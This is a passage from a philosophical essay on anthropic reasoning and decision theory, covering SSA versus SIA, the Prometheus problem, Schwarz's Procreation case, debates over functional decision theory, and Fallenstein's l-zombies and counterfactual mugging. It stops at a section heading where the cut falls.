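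### Whether the self-sampling assumption guarantees one's existence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, objects that a follower of SSA treats her own existence as guaranteed. Suppose the coin landed tails, and Alice and Bob are two of the ten people. Each assumes that they would also have existed on heads, and so keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads. But only one person would have existed on heads, so Alice and Bob cannot both be right, and that person might well have been neither of them.

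Hansen makes the same charge, which he calls *existential bias*, against two writers on the *Doomsday argument*. In his simplified version, humanity will number either one trillion or two trillion people in total, each with a prior probability of 1/2. A man learns that he is among the first trillion. In the models Hansen criticises, the probability of this is 1 if the total is one trillion and 1/2 if it is two trillion, so the man's credence in the smaller total should rise to 2/3.

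Hansen objects that these models start by making sure that the man exists, and only then find a place for him. He suggests that if there are only one trillion people, the man might have had a probability of 1/2 of being one of them and 1/2 of not existing. That gives four possibilities with a probability of 1/4 each:

- There are one trillion people, and he is one of them.
- There are one trillion people, and he does not exist.
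- There are two trillion people, and he is in the first trillion.
- There are two trillion people, and he is in the second trillion.

His existence rules out the second possibility, which raises the probability of the larger total to 2/3. His being among the first trillion rules out the fourth, which brings that probability back to 1/2 and removes the argument for an early doom. Pust would reject this reasoning because it uses the man's existence as evidence. Hansen answers that a person has to exist to weigh evidence, but it does not follow that his existence was bound to happen or that it is not evidence.

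Carlsmith suggests what is probably the best reply available to followers of SSA. Bob is asking what is true if the coin *did* land heads, and since he is certain that he exists, he exists in every world that might turn out to be the actual one. He need not claim that he *would have* existed if the coin had landed heads. Alice can say the same about herself without contradicting him, because each of them is describing what they would conclude on learning that the coin landed heads. The difference between "did" and "would have" here is the difference between a context and a circumstance in Kaplan's logic.

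The reply removes the contradiction, but it does not show that the credence in tails should be 1/2. Suppose the creator makes ten people however the coin lands, and waits an hour. If it landed heads, he then kills nine at random, and if it landed tails, he kills nobody. Either way, he rings a bell to tell whoever is left that it is over. A woman who hears the bell had a 1/10 chance of surviving on heads and was certain to survive on tails, so her credence in tails should rise from 1/2 to 10/11. Followers of either rule can agree, since she is in much the same position as the prisoner. She is also certain that she is alive in every remaining possibility, because if the coin landed heads, she is the one who survived. That certainty does not return her credence to 1/2.

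After the bell, there is one person if the coin landed heads and ten if it landed tails, as in the original case. A follower of SSA therefore has to say that being killed affects the evidence differently from never being created. She could appeal to Pust's distinction between existing and continuing to exist, since the survivor spent an hour certain that she existed but unsure whether she would last, and the woman in the original case did not. But it is hard to believe that the hour matters so much. If the creator cuts it to a second, and the victims die before they can think about the coin, it is not obvious whether the survivor should answer 10/11 or 1/2, or why a second should make the difference. This favours SIA, though anyone who accepts SIA for this reason also has to accept the trillion-to-one preference for the larger universe.

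### What the woman supposes and what she doubts

The woman in the coin case has eleven centred worlds to consider, one on heads and ten on tails. Under SIA, she gives each a credence of 1/11. Under SSA, she gives 1/2 to the heads world and 1/20 to each tails world. Her credences sum to 1 in both cases, and she exists in all eleven worlds. She is uncertain only about how the coin landed and which of the people she is.

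She considers her nonexistence only as a supposition. If she follows SIA by way of a hypothetical prior, she supposes that the creator might have made other people instead of her, and works out how likely this was on heads and on tails. She could skip this step and start with a credence of 1/11 in each centred world. Pust's objection would then not apply, because she would not be treating her existence as evidence. But she would have to explain why her starting credence that a fair coin landed tails is not 1/2.

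An agent's low prior probability of existing would not be a reason for her to doubt that she exists now, even if that probability depended on her own choices.

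## Choices that a creator predicted before deciding whether to create the chooser

If somebody predicted a woman's choices and then created her because he liked what he foresaw, her prior probability of existing would depend on those choices. Even though she is certain that she exists, she could reason that she would probably never have existed if she were going to choose differently.

### The Prometheus problem

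*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a chooser with two boxes in front of her that hold $100 each. She may take both or only Box B, and her choice has no other consequences. Before she chooses, a trustworthy being tells her that a god called Prometheus had many blueprints for possible human embryos. He created the people he expected to take only Box B in this situation, and filed the other blueprints away. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

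Newcomb's predictor decides how much money is in the opaque box, whereas Prometheus decided only whether to create someone who could take the money.

HonoreDB gives no figure for his accuracy. Suppose it is 99%, so that Prometheus creates 99 out of every 100 people who would take one box and 1 out of every 100 who would take both. Let *v* be what the chooser's life is worth to her in dollars, apart from the money in the boxes, and let never existing be worth 0 (an assumption that one could dispute). Before Prometheus decides, the two choices are worth:

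- One-boxing: 0.99 × (*v* + 100)
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × (*v* + 200)

One-boxing is ahead by 0.98*v* + 97, which is positive unless *v* is below about −99. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, one-boxing is worth $990,099 and two-boxing $10,002. At that value of *v*, Prometheus only has to be right more than 50.0025% of the time for one-boxing to stay ahead. If *v* is 0, so that the money is all she gains by existing, he has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

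For someone who takes her existence as given, one-boxing is worth *v* + 100 and two-boxing is worth *v* + 200. Two-boxing is therefore better by $100, whatever her life is worth and however accurately Prometheus predicts.

### Which theories use which calculation

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Prometheus made his decision before she was born, and nothing she does now can influence it.

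An evidential decision theorist who updates on her existence also takes both boxes. Her credence that she exists is already 1, so neither choice can give her evidence about whether she exists. Taking both boxes would be evidence that Prometheus predicted her choice wrongly, but his error would not make her worse off.

If she does not update, her answer depends on what she conditions on. Suppose she goes back to credences that leave her existence open, and asks how likely she is to exist given that she takes one box, and given that she takes both. Both probabilities are 1, because only someone who exists can take a box, so she still prefers the extra $100. To get 0.99 and 0.01, she has to condition on something that could be true even if Prometheus never creates her, such as "this blueprint would grow into a one-boxer". She is then comparing policies instead of acts. An evidential decision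 theorist who compares policies without updating takes one box, by the same calculation as the updateless chooser.

Some readers of HonoreDB's post thought that an updateless chooser should take both boxes. One argued that she is choosing for every version of herself who faces the decision, which excludes the versions that Prometheus never creates, who stay at zero whatever she does. He then suspected that he had misunderstood the theory, because her policy also affects how many versions there are. She one-boxes if her average includes the cases where she never exists, at a value of 0, but two-boxes if it includes only the cases where she exists, because she then compares *v* + 100 with *v* + 200. Both averages seem possible, and the rule of picking the best policy in advance does not determine which one she should use.

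For a functional decision theorist, it matters how Prometheus made his predictions. Her theory relies on a relation that Levinstein and Soares (2020) call *subjunctive dependence* in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Roughly, a prediction subjunctively depends on her choice if both depend on the output of the same decision function. If Prometheus worked out what her procedure would output in front of the two boxes, she imagines his prediction changing with her choice, and she takes one box. If he looked for a gene common among one-boxers, she takes both boxes.

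The online essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects to distinctions of this sort. It argues that if two methods always make the same predictions, it should not matter which one the predictor used. If the gene and the more laborious method would have picked out the same blueprints, it would be odd if the chooser needed to know which one Prometheus used before she could decide. A defender of FDT could answer that if the predicted choice matches the gene in every case, however people reason, then their reasoning never affects the prediction, and the chooser should take both boxes whichever method Prometheus used. This makes FDT consistent, but she still needs to know why the two methods agree.

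### "I already exist, so nothing is at stake"

Most people who take both boxes reason that they exist, and that taking an extra $100 will not undo that. ArisKatsaris, an early commenter on HonoreDB's post, gave a more vivid example in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and is right 99.99% of the time. ArisKatsaris would still take the million. He wrote that there might be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for every one like him, but he already knew which kind he was.

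But the same reasoning applies in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the chooser can see a million dollars and might say that nothing she does will make it disappear. Followers of CDT and EDT (with updating) can accept taking both boxes in both cases. A functional decision theorist who leaves the $1,000 behind after seeing the million has already rejected this reasoning, so she cannot use it to defend taking both of Prometheus's boxes unless the cases differ in a relevant way.

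A person who knows that the transparent problem is coming can commit to one-boxing, but nobody can commit to anything before Prometheus picks up her blueprint. However, one commenter suggested a transparent problem in which the predictor fills the box before the chooser is born, so she can't commit in advance either. A functional decision theorist would still take one box, because her calculation depends on what her procedure outputs, not on whether she could have committed beforehand.

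A more important difference is what happens to people who would two-box. In the transparent problem, most of them end up in front of an empty box, wishing they were a different sort of person. Most of the people Prometheus rejects never exist, so they have no wishes and nobody has deprived them of anything. Someone who thinks never existing is no loss could consistently take one box in the transparent problem and both in this one. But her reason would be about the value of existing, not the general claim that a chooser should ignore whatever is already settled.

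*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* tests the general claim with a case that doesn't involve nonexistence. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each person and wakes only those he expects to cut off one of their own legs, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. He is right 99.9% of the time, and being awake is very good. FDT says that a person who has been woken should cut off her leg when the thirty years are up. The essay argues that this is crazy, because by then she is certain to be awake. All the sleepers exist, and those who never wake up miss a great deal, so anyone who finds this recommendation absurd has an objection to FDT that would remain even if we knew exactly how to value never existing.

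omnizoid's blog post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* discusses a creator who makes only people he expects to cut off their legs. omnizoid's opponent Heighn, who defends FDT, agrees that its followers would cut off their legs. Heighn's reason is that a person's decision procedure makes this decision twice, once when she has the saw in her hand and once in the creator's head while he considers whether to create her. omnizoid replies that she makes decisions only after she exists.

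Heighn's description would be literally true if the creator ran a conscious simulation. The chooser might then be the simulation, and even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to one-box. Let *p* be her credence that she is a simulation Prometheus is running to decide whether to create the person. If she is, the person will be created only if she one-boxes. If she is the person, one-boxing costs her $100. With *v* at $1,000,000, CDT recommends one-boxing whenever *p* is above about 1 in 10,000, provided that the simulation wants the person to exist. But Prometheus had blueprints, and the story does not mention a simulation. If he only studied a drawing and drew conclusions from it, there was no simulation that the chooser could be.

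### Evolution as the creator

HonoreDB meant the Prometheus problem as a challenge to one-boxers. Natural selection, which he nicknames Azathoth, is a creator of a sort for people. It tends to produce organisms that go on to reproduce, much as Prometheus tended to create people who take one box. So if a one-boxer can say that she exists because she is going to take one box, she should also be able to say that she exists because she is going to have many children. Any theory that recommends one-boxing would then also recommend maximising the number of one's descendants, even by cheating, rape or murder where those would work. He finds this conclusion repugnant and ends by asking his readers to refute it.

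Many of them replied that evolution does not predict anyone's choices. Prometheus examined a blueprint to predict what a particular person would do, whereas natural selection works through what her ancestors did. A woman who decides against having children does not make her own birth any less likely, because her birth required only that her parents had children.

HonoreDB answered that a predictor need not be so sophisticated. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor could find the past player who most resembles the chooser, and fill the opaque box if that player one-boxed. He thinks that one-boxers should still one-box if the resemblance is close enough. Evolution would then be a predictor that relies on what the chooser's parents did.

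One reader analysed this version by supposing a 95% chance that a person makes the same choice as her parents. The reader argued that she exists only because her parents chose to reproduce, so given that she exists, the probability that they did is 1, and evolution's "prediction" is settled in her favour whatever she does. HonoreDB correctly pointed out that this reasoning would also justify two-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem. The calculation takes her existence as given, which a functional decision theorist does not do.

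She must instead reply that her ancestors' choices did not depend on the output of her procedure. They would have depended on it only if her ancestors had considered the same question in much the same way, and hardly any of them can have wondered whether to have children in order to have existed. As one commenter noted, a person who decides based on considerations that never occurred to her ancestors has no control over what they did, even in FDT's unusual sense of control.

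This reply would not hold everywhere. Another commenter imagined a planet where conditions have stayed the same for very many generations and no generation can leave a message for the next. Its inhabitants might all have gone through the same reasoning about evolution. He said he would take the argument seriously if he lived there.

Other readers compared the case to the smoking lesion problem, where not smoking would be a sign of good health but would not remove the lesion. Here, the lesion corresponds to genes that make people put other things ahead of reproduction. A person with such genes was less likely to be born, since her ancestors probably carried some of them. Deciding to have few children is a sign that she has these genes, but it does not give them to her. Under both CDT and FDT, she should therefore ignore evolution and have as many children as she wants.

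The comparison depends on what the genes affect. One commenter suggested that a problem resembles Newcomb's if the past event is linked to the chooser's final decision, and resembles the smoking lesion if the event is linked only to an urge, which she can notice and resist. Genes seem much more likely to give people urges than to determine what they conclude from an argument about decision theory.

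The argument is more threatening to an evidential decision theorist who evaluates policies without updating. Suppose her prior credences give a person disposed to have many children a 5.1% chance of being born, and a person disposed to have few a 5% chance. If her life is worth $1,000,000, she should accept a cost of up to about $19,600 to have the larger family, even though the genes are only a common cause. This doesn't follow if the genes affect only which urges she feels. A policy specifies what to do about each possible urge, so it would then be no evidence about her genes, and the two probabilities would be equal.

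Parents are more like Prometheus than evolution is, because they can have expectations about a particular child. One commenter imagined a mother who had a son because she was 99.9% certain that he would support the Boston Celtics. The commenter thought it insane that, if he grew up to hate both her and the team, he would have to support it anyway because he values his existence. FDT would rarely require this. The mother's confidence probably came from knowing that boys who grow up in Boston tend to support the local team, and that prediction does not depend on how her son would reason about whether to support it. But if she had somehow worked out his adult reasoning in advance, and would not have had him unless it led him to support the Celtics, FDT would recommend supporting the team as long as he valued existing enough.

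### Schwarz's Procreation case

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which no creator makes predictions. A person is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a good chance that he would have done so and she would not exist. She would much rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. Her father's decision is in the past, so CDT recommends staying childless, which gives her a happy life.

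Heighn puts numbers on the case in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. A childless life is worth $1,000,000 and a life with children is worth $100,000. The father's decision matches the output of FDT with a probability of 0.99. A functional decision theorist then calculates:

- Having children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000
- Staying childless: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A causal decision theorist compares $100,000 with $1,000,000. Heighn concedes that she has the better life, but objects that the two women face different problems, because only one of them follows the same theory as her father. He proposes a fairer version, Procreation*, in which the father followed the same theory as his child. In this version, functional decision theorists have children and exist miserably. A father who followed CDT would almost certainly have stayed childless, in which case his causal decision theorist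 daughter would never exist.

Heighn also considers a father who followed CDT regardless of his child's theory. He says that a functional decision theorist would then be happy and childless, while a causal decision theorist would almost certainly not exist. But a father who followed CDT was unlikely to have any child, whatever theory the child would have followed. The functional decision theorist looks better off only because Heighn assumes that she exists and does not assume that the causal decision theorist does.

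The table below uses Heighn's figures and treats the two children alike. It assumes that a father does what his theory recommends 99% of the time, and that FDT recommends having children.

| Theory the father followed | FDT child, before birth | CDT child, before birth | FDT child, if she exists | CDT child, if she exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | $99,000 | $990,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
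| CDT | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The child's own theory | $99,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Among children who exist, causal decision theorists never do worse than followers of functional decision theory (FDT). When outcomes are judged before birth, FDT's followers do better only if the father shared the child's theory. In Schwarz's original case, they do worse by both standards. Schwarz likewise told a reader that he cannot see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better there.

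One commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that even in Procreation*, the person deciding already exists. Heighn answered that that person's decision procedure runs first in her father, and runs again in her only if it outputs "have children". He added that if we insist she exists, then her father had children, so she will too, and there is not much left to decide. That goes too far if their choices match only 99% of the time, since hers could still differ from his.

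### Whether the case is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. They don't claim that FDT gives the best results in every problem. A demon could torture everyone who follows FDT, or everyone who follows CDT, and this would not be evidence about which theory is right.

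Heighn argues that Procreation fails this test because it penalises the functional decision theorist for following FDT, not for anything she decides. When omnizoid suggested that she could do better by following CDT, Heighn replied that this was not one of her options, since she was choosing whether to have children and not which theory to follow.

Part of this complaint seems right. Whether the father has a child depends on what FDT recommends. That recommendation determines how a daughter who follows FDT would behave, but not how a daughter who follows CDT would. So the link between behaviour and outcome differs between the two women because they follow different theories, which the fairness condition is supposed to rule out.

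But the complaint also relies on FDT's own way of describing the case. Suppose a neighbour watches the two women, who both exist, both have fathers who followed FDT, and can both choose between a happy childless life and a miserable life with children. The neighbour sees no demon treating them differently. The functional decision theorist is miserable because she had children, although she was free not to. Her chance of existing is relevant to the comparison only if we already agree that she should consider it when she chooses.

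Schwarz objects more broadly to the fairness test. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because her payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which she cannot control. FDT passes every fair test only if "depends on the agent's behaviour" is understood in FDT's sense. Followers of EDT could equally define a fair problem in terms of what their behaviour is evidence for, and EDT would then often do better than FDT.

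Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates the objection with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. As in the original Newcomb problem, the chooser may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. But here a demon has worked out what she would do in the original problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would two-box there and nothing if she would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes, since nothing counts against doing so. People who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this case unfair and the original fair, because each rewards people for a disposition.

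A defender of FDT can point out that Newcomb's Revenge rewards people for what they would do in a different problem, while the original rewards them for what they do in the one they face. This distinction is real, and it is the reason for the words "in the problem at hand". It is less clear why it should matter to someone who wants to know which disposition will leave her better off, since a disposition to one-box has consequences in both problems. One commenter gave the practical answer that people often trust others after judging how they would act, and hardly ever meet a demon who pays them for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that the resemblance to Newcomb's problem may depend on an oversimplified picture of what people want, because somebody who cares about integrity, or about the other person, already has a reason to keep her word without FDT.

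Heighn's complaint does not apply to Procreation*, because every child in it has a father who reasoned as she does, but this does not settle the dispute. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should give good results in whatever situation a person finds herself, however it came about. By that standard, the causal decision theorist who exists has made the better choice, even though few people like her exist. Schwarz admits he cannot prove that his standard is better than one that also counts how likely each situation is to arise.

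### Whether the stories describe impossible worlds

Some defenders of FDT argue that it loses only in situations that could never occur. If Prometheus were infallible, for example, nobody he created could take both boxes. A story in which somebody takes both and gets $200 would be contradictory, so it would not be evidence for CDT.

A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* argued in 2019 that the child in Procreation would not exist if she and her father were certain to decide alike. She has children because she wants to exist, and her father must have reasoned the same way about *his* father, and so on back through the family. But the first ancestor to follow FDT did not owe his existence to a father who followed it, so he had no reason to accept a miserable life and would have stayed childless. Another reader wrote in 2022 that the father could not have faced the same choice as his child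 unless his own existence had also depended on it.

Schwarz answered that none of his cases involves certainty, since his predictors are very reliable but can be wrong. In Procreation, the child has only *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and she could have good evidence for this even if it is false. Either kind of uncertainty removes the contradiction. A Prometheus who is right 99% of the time will sometimes create a person who takes both boxes. A family of FDT followers can also exist if the first of them had a false belief about his father or did not do what FDT recommended.

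Allowing for uncertainty makes FDT's recommendation less extreme, however. Let *r* be the child's credence that her father's decision depended on the same output as hers, and suppose that otherwise he would have had her anyway. On Heighn's figures, the two outputs are worth:

- Having children: *r* × $99,000 + (1 − *r*) × $100,000
- Staying childless: *r* × $10,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000

Even under FDT, having children is the better choice only if *r* is above about 0.91, so a daughter who merely suspects that her father was in her position should stay childless. If a life with children were worth $900,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.1, but she would give up only a tenth of the value of her life by having children. FDT therefore requires a large sacrifice only if she is nearly certain that her existence depended on her willingness to make it. Schwarz can consistently describe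 such a case, but the daughter would need much stronger evidence about her father than most people could ever have.

### The best person to create and the best thing to do

Almost everyone agrees that a well-wisher who could adjust the chooser's blueprint before Prometheus looked at it should make her a one-boxer. HonoreDB remarks that this might even be a way to build an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. Critics of FDT can accept all of this. omnizoid grants that being the type of agent who acts irrationally can be beneficial, but denies that this makes the act rational. On his view, if the agent already has the reward for an irrational disposition, she gains nothing by acting on it.

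Schwarz makes a related distinction between deciding and *binding* oneself. A person who binds herself to a plan ensures that she will later carry it out without making a further decision. Schwarz is willing to accept that binding oneself would be rational for someone who knows about Newcomb's problem in advance, but somebody Prometheus created cannot have done so in time. If her design compels her to take one box, she will take it, and advice is pointless. If it does not, she still has to decide, and she is certain to be $100 richer if she takes both.

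Defenders of FDT have shown that if predictions depend on the output of a person's decision procedure, a procedure that takes one box gives its owner a better chance of existing, and that FDT gives the better result before birth in Procreation*. They have not shown that somebody who already exists should choose by that standard. The critics have shown that choosing this way leaves her worse off, and that in Procreation she loses most of what makes her life good. That would refute FDT if a rational person had to take her existence as given when she chooses, but defenders of FDT deny that she must, and the cases alone cannot prove it.

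A commenter called dxu suggested a reason for the chooser not to take her existence as given. She might be only a hypothetical version of herself, and her decision might settle whether she is hypothetical or real. His example was blackmail, but the suggestion applies equally to the Prometheus problem. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

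## Whether a mind that is never run can make a decision

Schwarz was sure that he was real. A hypothetical Schwarz that existed only as a program nobody had ever run would be just as sure if somebody ran it, and would say so in the same words. In 2014 the decision theorist Benja Fallenstein used such minds to ask how far a person can rely on "I think, therefore I am" when making a choice.

### Minds that nobody runs

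An *l-zombie* (short for "logical zombie") is a program that would carry out a human being's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. The name comes from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that has an ordinary brain and body, and walks and talks, but has no experiences. Unlike a philosophical zombie, an l-zombie does nothing. Suppose an engineer writes a program that would think exactly like some possible woman, but nobody ever runs it. The program would correctly think "I think, therefore I am" if somebody ran it, but since nobody does, the woman doesn't exist.

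The story doesn't need the engineer. A programmer could write any program as one very long number, and Fallenstein assumes that numbers exist whether or not anyone writes them down. So there is an l-zombie for every human mind that a computer or brain could produce but never does.

This assumes that a program could carry out human thought, and that it has no experiences unless something physically runs it. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the second assumption. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* illustrates his view with the Game of Life, a program that follows a few short rules. If some version of it would contain a conscious being, then on Tegmark's view that being has its experiences even if nobody runs the program. If he is right, there are no l-zombies. Fallenstein also doubts that l-zombies exist, but because space may be infinite, in which case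 every physically possible human brain probably exists somewhere. Since this isn't certain, it is still worth asking how people should reason in a universe too small to contain every possible mind.

### Why it seems safe to conclude that one exists

Suppose that only one in a trillion possible human minds ever runs. A woman in this universe might refuse to use her own experience as evidence, because an l-zombie in her place would also claim to have experiences. She would then have to conclude that she is almost certainly an l-zombie.

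The apparent simplicity of her universe's laws is not enough to show that she exists, even if simple universes are more likely to be real. Physicists have not finished working out the laws, and some unrun simulation begins with a person who has false memories of evidence for simple laws. Even if she has the laws right, she would need to know that they produce *her*. In a world like ours where somebody once intervened to stop orchids from evolving, physicists might find the same laws as ours, but a computer that ran those laws from the beginning would produce our world, with orchids, instead of theirs. Her best evidence that the laws produce her is her own existence, which she has refused to use.

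Fallenstein finds this conclusion unacceptable and considers what would happen if every possible mind followed the rule "conclude that you exist". Everyone who exists would be right. The l-zombies would be wrong, but nobody would ever actually have their mistaken thoughts. If every possible mind instead refused to use its experience as evidence, every actual person would be nearly certain of something false.

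This defence of the cogito differs from Descartes's. On this defence, the same reasoning would still mislead an l-zombie, but that does no harm. The possibility of being an l-zombie also differs from Thorpe's demon, who destroys every self but leaves the sound of the rain and the belief that it is raining. An l-zombie hears no sounds and has no beliefs, so any experience that occurs, whoever it belongs to, is not an l-zombie's.

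The defence works only if the l-zombies' mistakes have no effect on anything that matters. They usually have none, which is also why a small doubt about one's own existence seldom changes a decision. But the mistakes can matter when there is a predictor.

### A predictor who acts on an unrun mind's choice

In a *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor asks for a loss after one outcome of a coin toss, and would have paid, after the other outcome, only those she foresaw would accept the loss. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the predictor has not yet looked up. If the digit is odd, she will ask for $1,000. If it is even, she will pay $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would have handed over the $1,000. For someone who thinks the two are equally likely, a policy of paying is worth

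0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

But the digit turns out to be odd, and by then the chooser would lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing. Carlsmith uses a digit of pi because a coin would make it easier for her to console herself that another version of her is collecting the million in some other branch of a quantum universe.

Fallenstein's version has much higher stakes. The predictor tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, she tells the chooser so and offers either to save humanity, by building a benevolent AI, or to destroy it. If it lands tails, she saves humanity only if she predicts that the chooser would have told her to destroy it.

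| What the chooser would say after heads | Heads (probability 0.001) | Tails (probability 0.999) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Save humanity" | Humanity survives | Humanity dies | 0.001 |
| "Destroy humanity" | Humanity dies | Humanity survives | 0.999 |

The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for an answer.

Before the toss, anyone who cared about humanity would want the chooser to be someone who would say "destroy humanity". Once the coin has landed heads, that answer kills everybody. Carlsmith discusses a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires someone who is certain of each option's outcome to choose the best one. By this principle, the chooser should save humanity. An updateless chooser, who uses the probabilities from before the toss, tells the predictor to destroy humanity.

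Fallenstein thinks the updateless answer is probably right because of what happens if the coin lands tails. If the predictor then works out the chooser's answer without simulating her, the train of thought that begins "I have just heard that the coin landed heads" never takes place, even though the chooser may be alive. A mind that would have that train of thought if it were run is an l-zombie, and humanity's survival depends on what it would conclude. If it would conclude "I am having this experience, so the coin really did land heads, so I should save humanity", the predictor destroys humanity. This rule did no harm when l-zombies affected nothing, but here it leads to disaster 999 times in 1,000. The chooser cannot follow the rule only when she is real, because this l-zombie is by definition a program that would reason exactly as she does.

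### A coin that landed before anyone could commit

Many people defend the updateless answer with the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the transparent Newcomb problem. Even a causal decision theorist who expected to face the predictor tomorrow would want to commit today to saying "destroy humanity", so a good theory should recommend that answer even to someone who hasn't committed in advance.

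Philosophers dispute whether this counts against the standard theories. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend them on the grounds that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

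In 2010 Fallenstein believed that the value of committing in advance was the only reason to accept the loss, and described a case where that reason is absent. The toss happened a million years ago, and after tails the predictor would have made the sky green. Humans have always seen a blue sky, so they have always had enough information to work out that the coin landed heads. Therefore, nobody has ever had a reason to commit to an answer that helps only on tails. Fallenstein concluded at the time that the chooser should refuse the loss, which in the high-stakes version means saving humanity.

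By 2014 Fallenstein had switched to the opposite view. If the sky had turned green a million years ago, nobody would have lived the chooser's life or remembered her blue skies. Her mind would have been an l-zombie throughout, meaning that it was never run. But the predictor could still have worked out what that mind would say and acted on the answer. Reasoning from "I exist and the sky is blue, so the coin landed heads" is therefore no safer than reasoning from "I have just heard that the coin landed heads".

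The blue sky may not remove every reason to commit. A woman who has never heard of the predictor knows that the sky is blue, but not how its colour affects the bet. For all she knows, the predictor asks for the loss under a green sky and rewards people under a blue sky who would have accepted it. She might therefore want to commit in advance to accepting such losses whatever the colour. Ruling this out requires assuming that everybody has always known the terms of the bet. Under that assumption, only an argument like Fallenstein's is left.

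A reader of Carlsmith's essay describes a similar limit on self-binding in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists who change how they make decisions will one-box against predictions made after the change, but will still two-box against earlier ones, because no later self-improvement gives them a reason to care about a box the predictor has already filled.

*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (Wei Dai, 2010) describes a case with the same structure. A predictor gives a woman a button and says that a million years ago the predictor hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether the woman would press the button, and tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed tails, the predictor left the device inactive. If it landed heads and the predictor expected a press, she set the device to destroy the Earth immediately after the press. If it landed heads and she expected no press, she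 set it to destroy the Earth right then, a million years ago.

The woman can see that the Earth is still here. If she leaves the button alone, nothing bad will happen, but if she presses it, the device may go off. Updating on her existence therefore seems to tell her to leave it alone. Now let *H* be the value of the last million years and *F* the value of the future. With an accurate predictor, the two policies are worth:

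- Pressing: 0.5 × *H* + 0.5 × (*H* + *F*) = *H* + 0.5*F*
- Not pressing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (*H* + *F*) = 0.5*H* + 0.5*F*

Pressing is better by 0.5*H*, so Dai thinks she should press if the past million years were on balance worth having. The future cancels out because it occurs in half of all outcomes under either policy. Fallenstein agrees that she should press, because if she would not press, there was an even chance that neither she nor anyone else who might wonder about the button would ever have lived.

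### From the person to the procedure

As a person, the chooser knows that the coin landed heads. Fallenstein asks her to think of herself instead as the procedure she carries out. That procedure would give the same answer on heads and on tails, and it affects what happens in both cases, so its existence as a mathematical object doesn't show which way the coin landed.

Carlsmith offers a less outlandish case in which the procedure seems to matter more than the person. Someone copies a deterministic AI perfectly and puts the two in identical rooms, light-years apart. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. Nothing that happens in one room can affect the other in time, so under CDT each AI should take the $1,000. But they are certain to do the same thing, so they will end up with either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Carlsmith thinks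 that taking the $1,000 would be crazy. If one AI wanted a word to appear on the other's whiteboard, it would only have to write the word on its own whiteboard.

This no longer looks like magic if the same procedure runs in both rooms. But Fallenstein's argument has to cover a case where the relevant train of thought never runs at all if the coin lands tails.

Vladimir Nesov takes that step in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. In his example, five distant rooms are numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, and any copies of a person inside will all write the same whole number on a blackboard. A room contains a copy only if its number is within one of the number they write. If they write 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If they would write 7, all five rooms are empty. The choice determines which copies exist, if any, so Nesov thinks it makes more sense to identify the agent with the algorithm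 the copies follow than with any one copy.

The obvious objection is that a person is not an algorithm. An algorithm is a set of instructions, so it isn't born and doesn't get hungry. The chooser could accept this and still care about everything that depends on the procedure she follows, just as a judge can consider how other courts will use her reasoning without believing that she *is* the reasoning. But it does not follow that she should care about what would have happened on tails, since she knows that the coin landed heads.

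She also has to decide which procedure to identify with. Hardly anyone else will ever carry out a procedure that includes all her memories, but many people, most of them nothing like her, may share it if it is only her general way of dealing with predictors. Nesov warns that the more knowledge a person sets aside, the more possible situations she has to weigh, until she is trying to follow an algorithm that nobody in her position could carry out.

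Carlsmith has a similar worry about how far back the chooser should go. In the pi case she must set aside her knowledge that the digit is odd but keep what she knows about the predictor's offer, and there may never have been a time when she knew about the offer but not the digit. Going further back does not obviously help. As a child she may have had beliefs she now thinks foolish, and before her birth she had none. Carlsmith asks whether she should also forget the basic facts of logic, and admits that he does not know how to choose a starting point. Identifying with a procedure therefore doesn't by itself tell her which probabilities to use.

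### Whether an unrun program outputs anything

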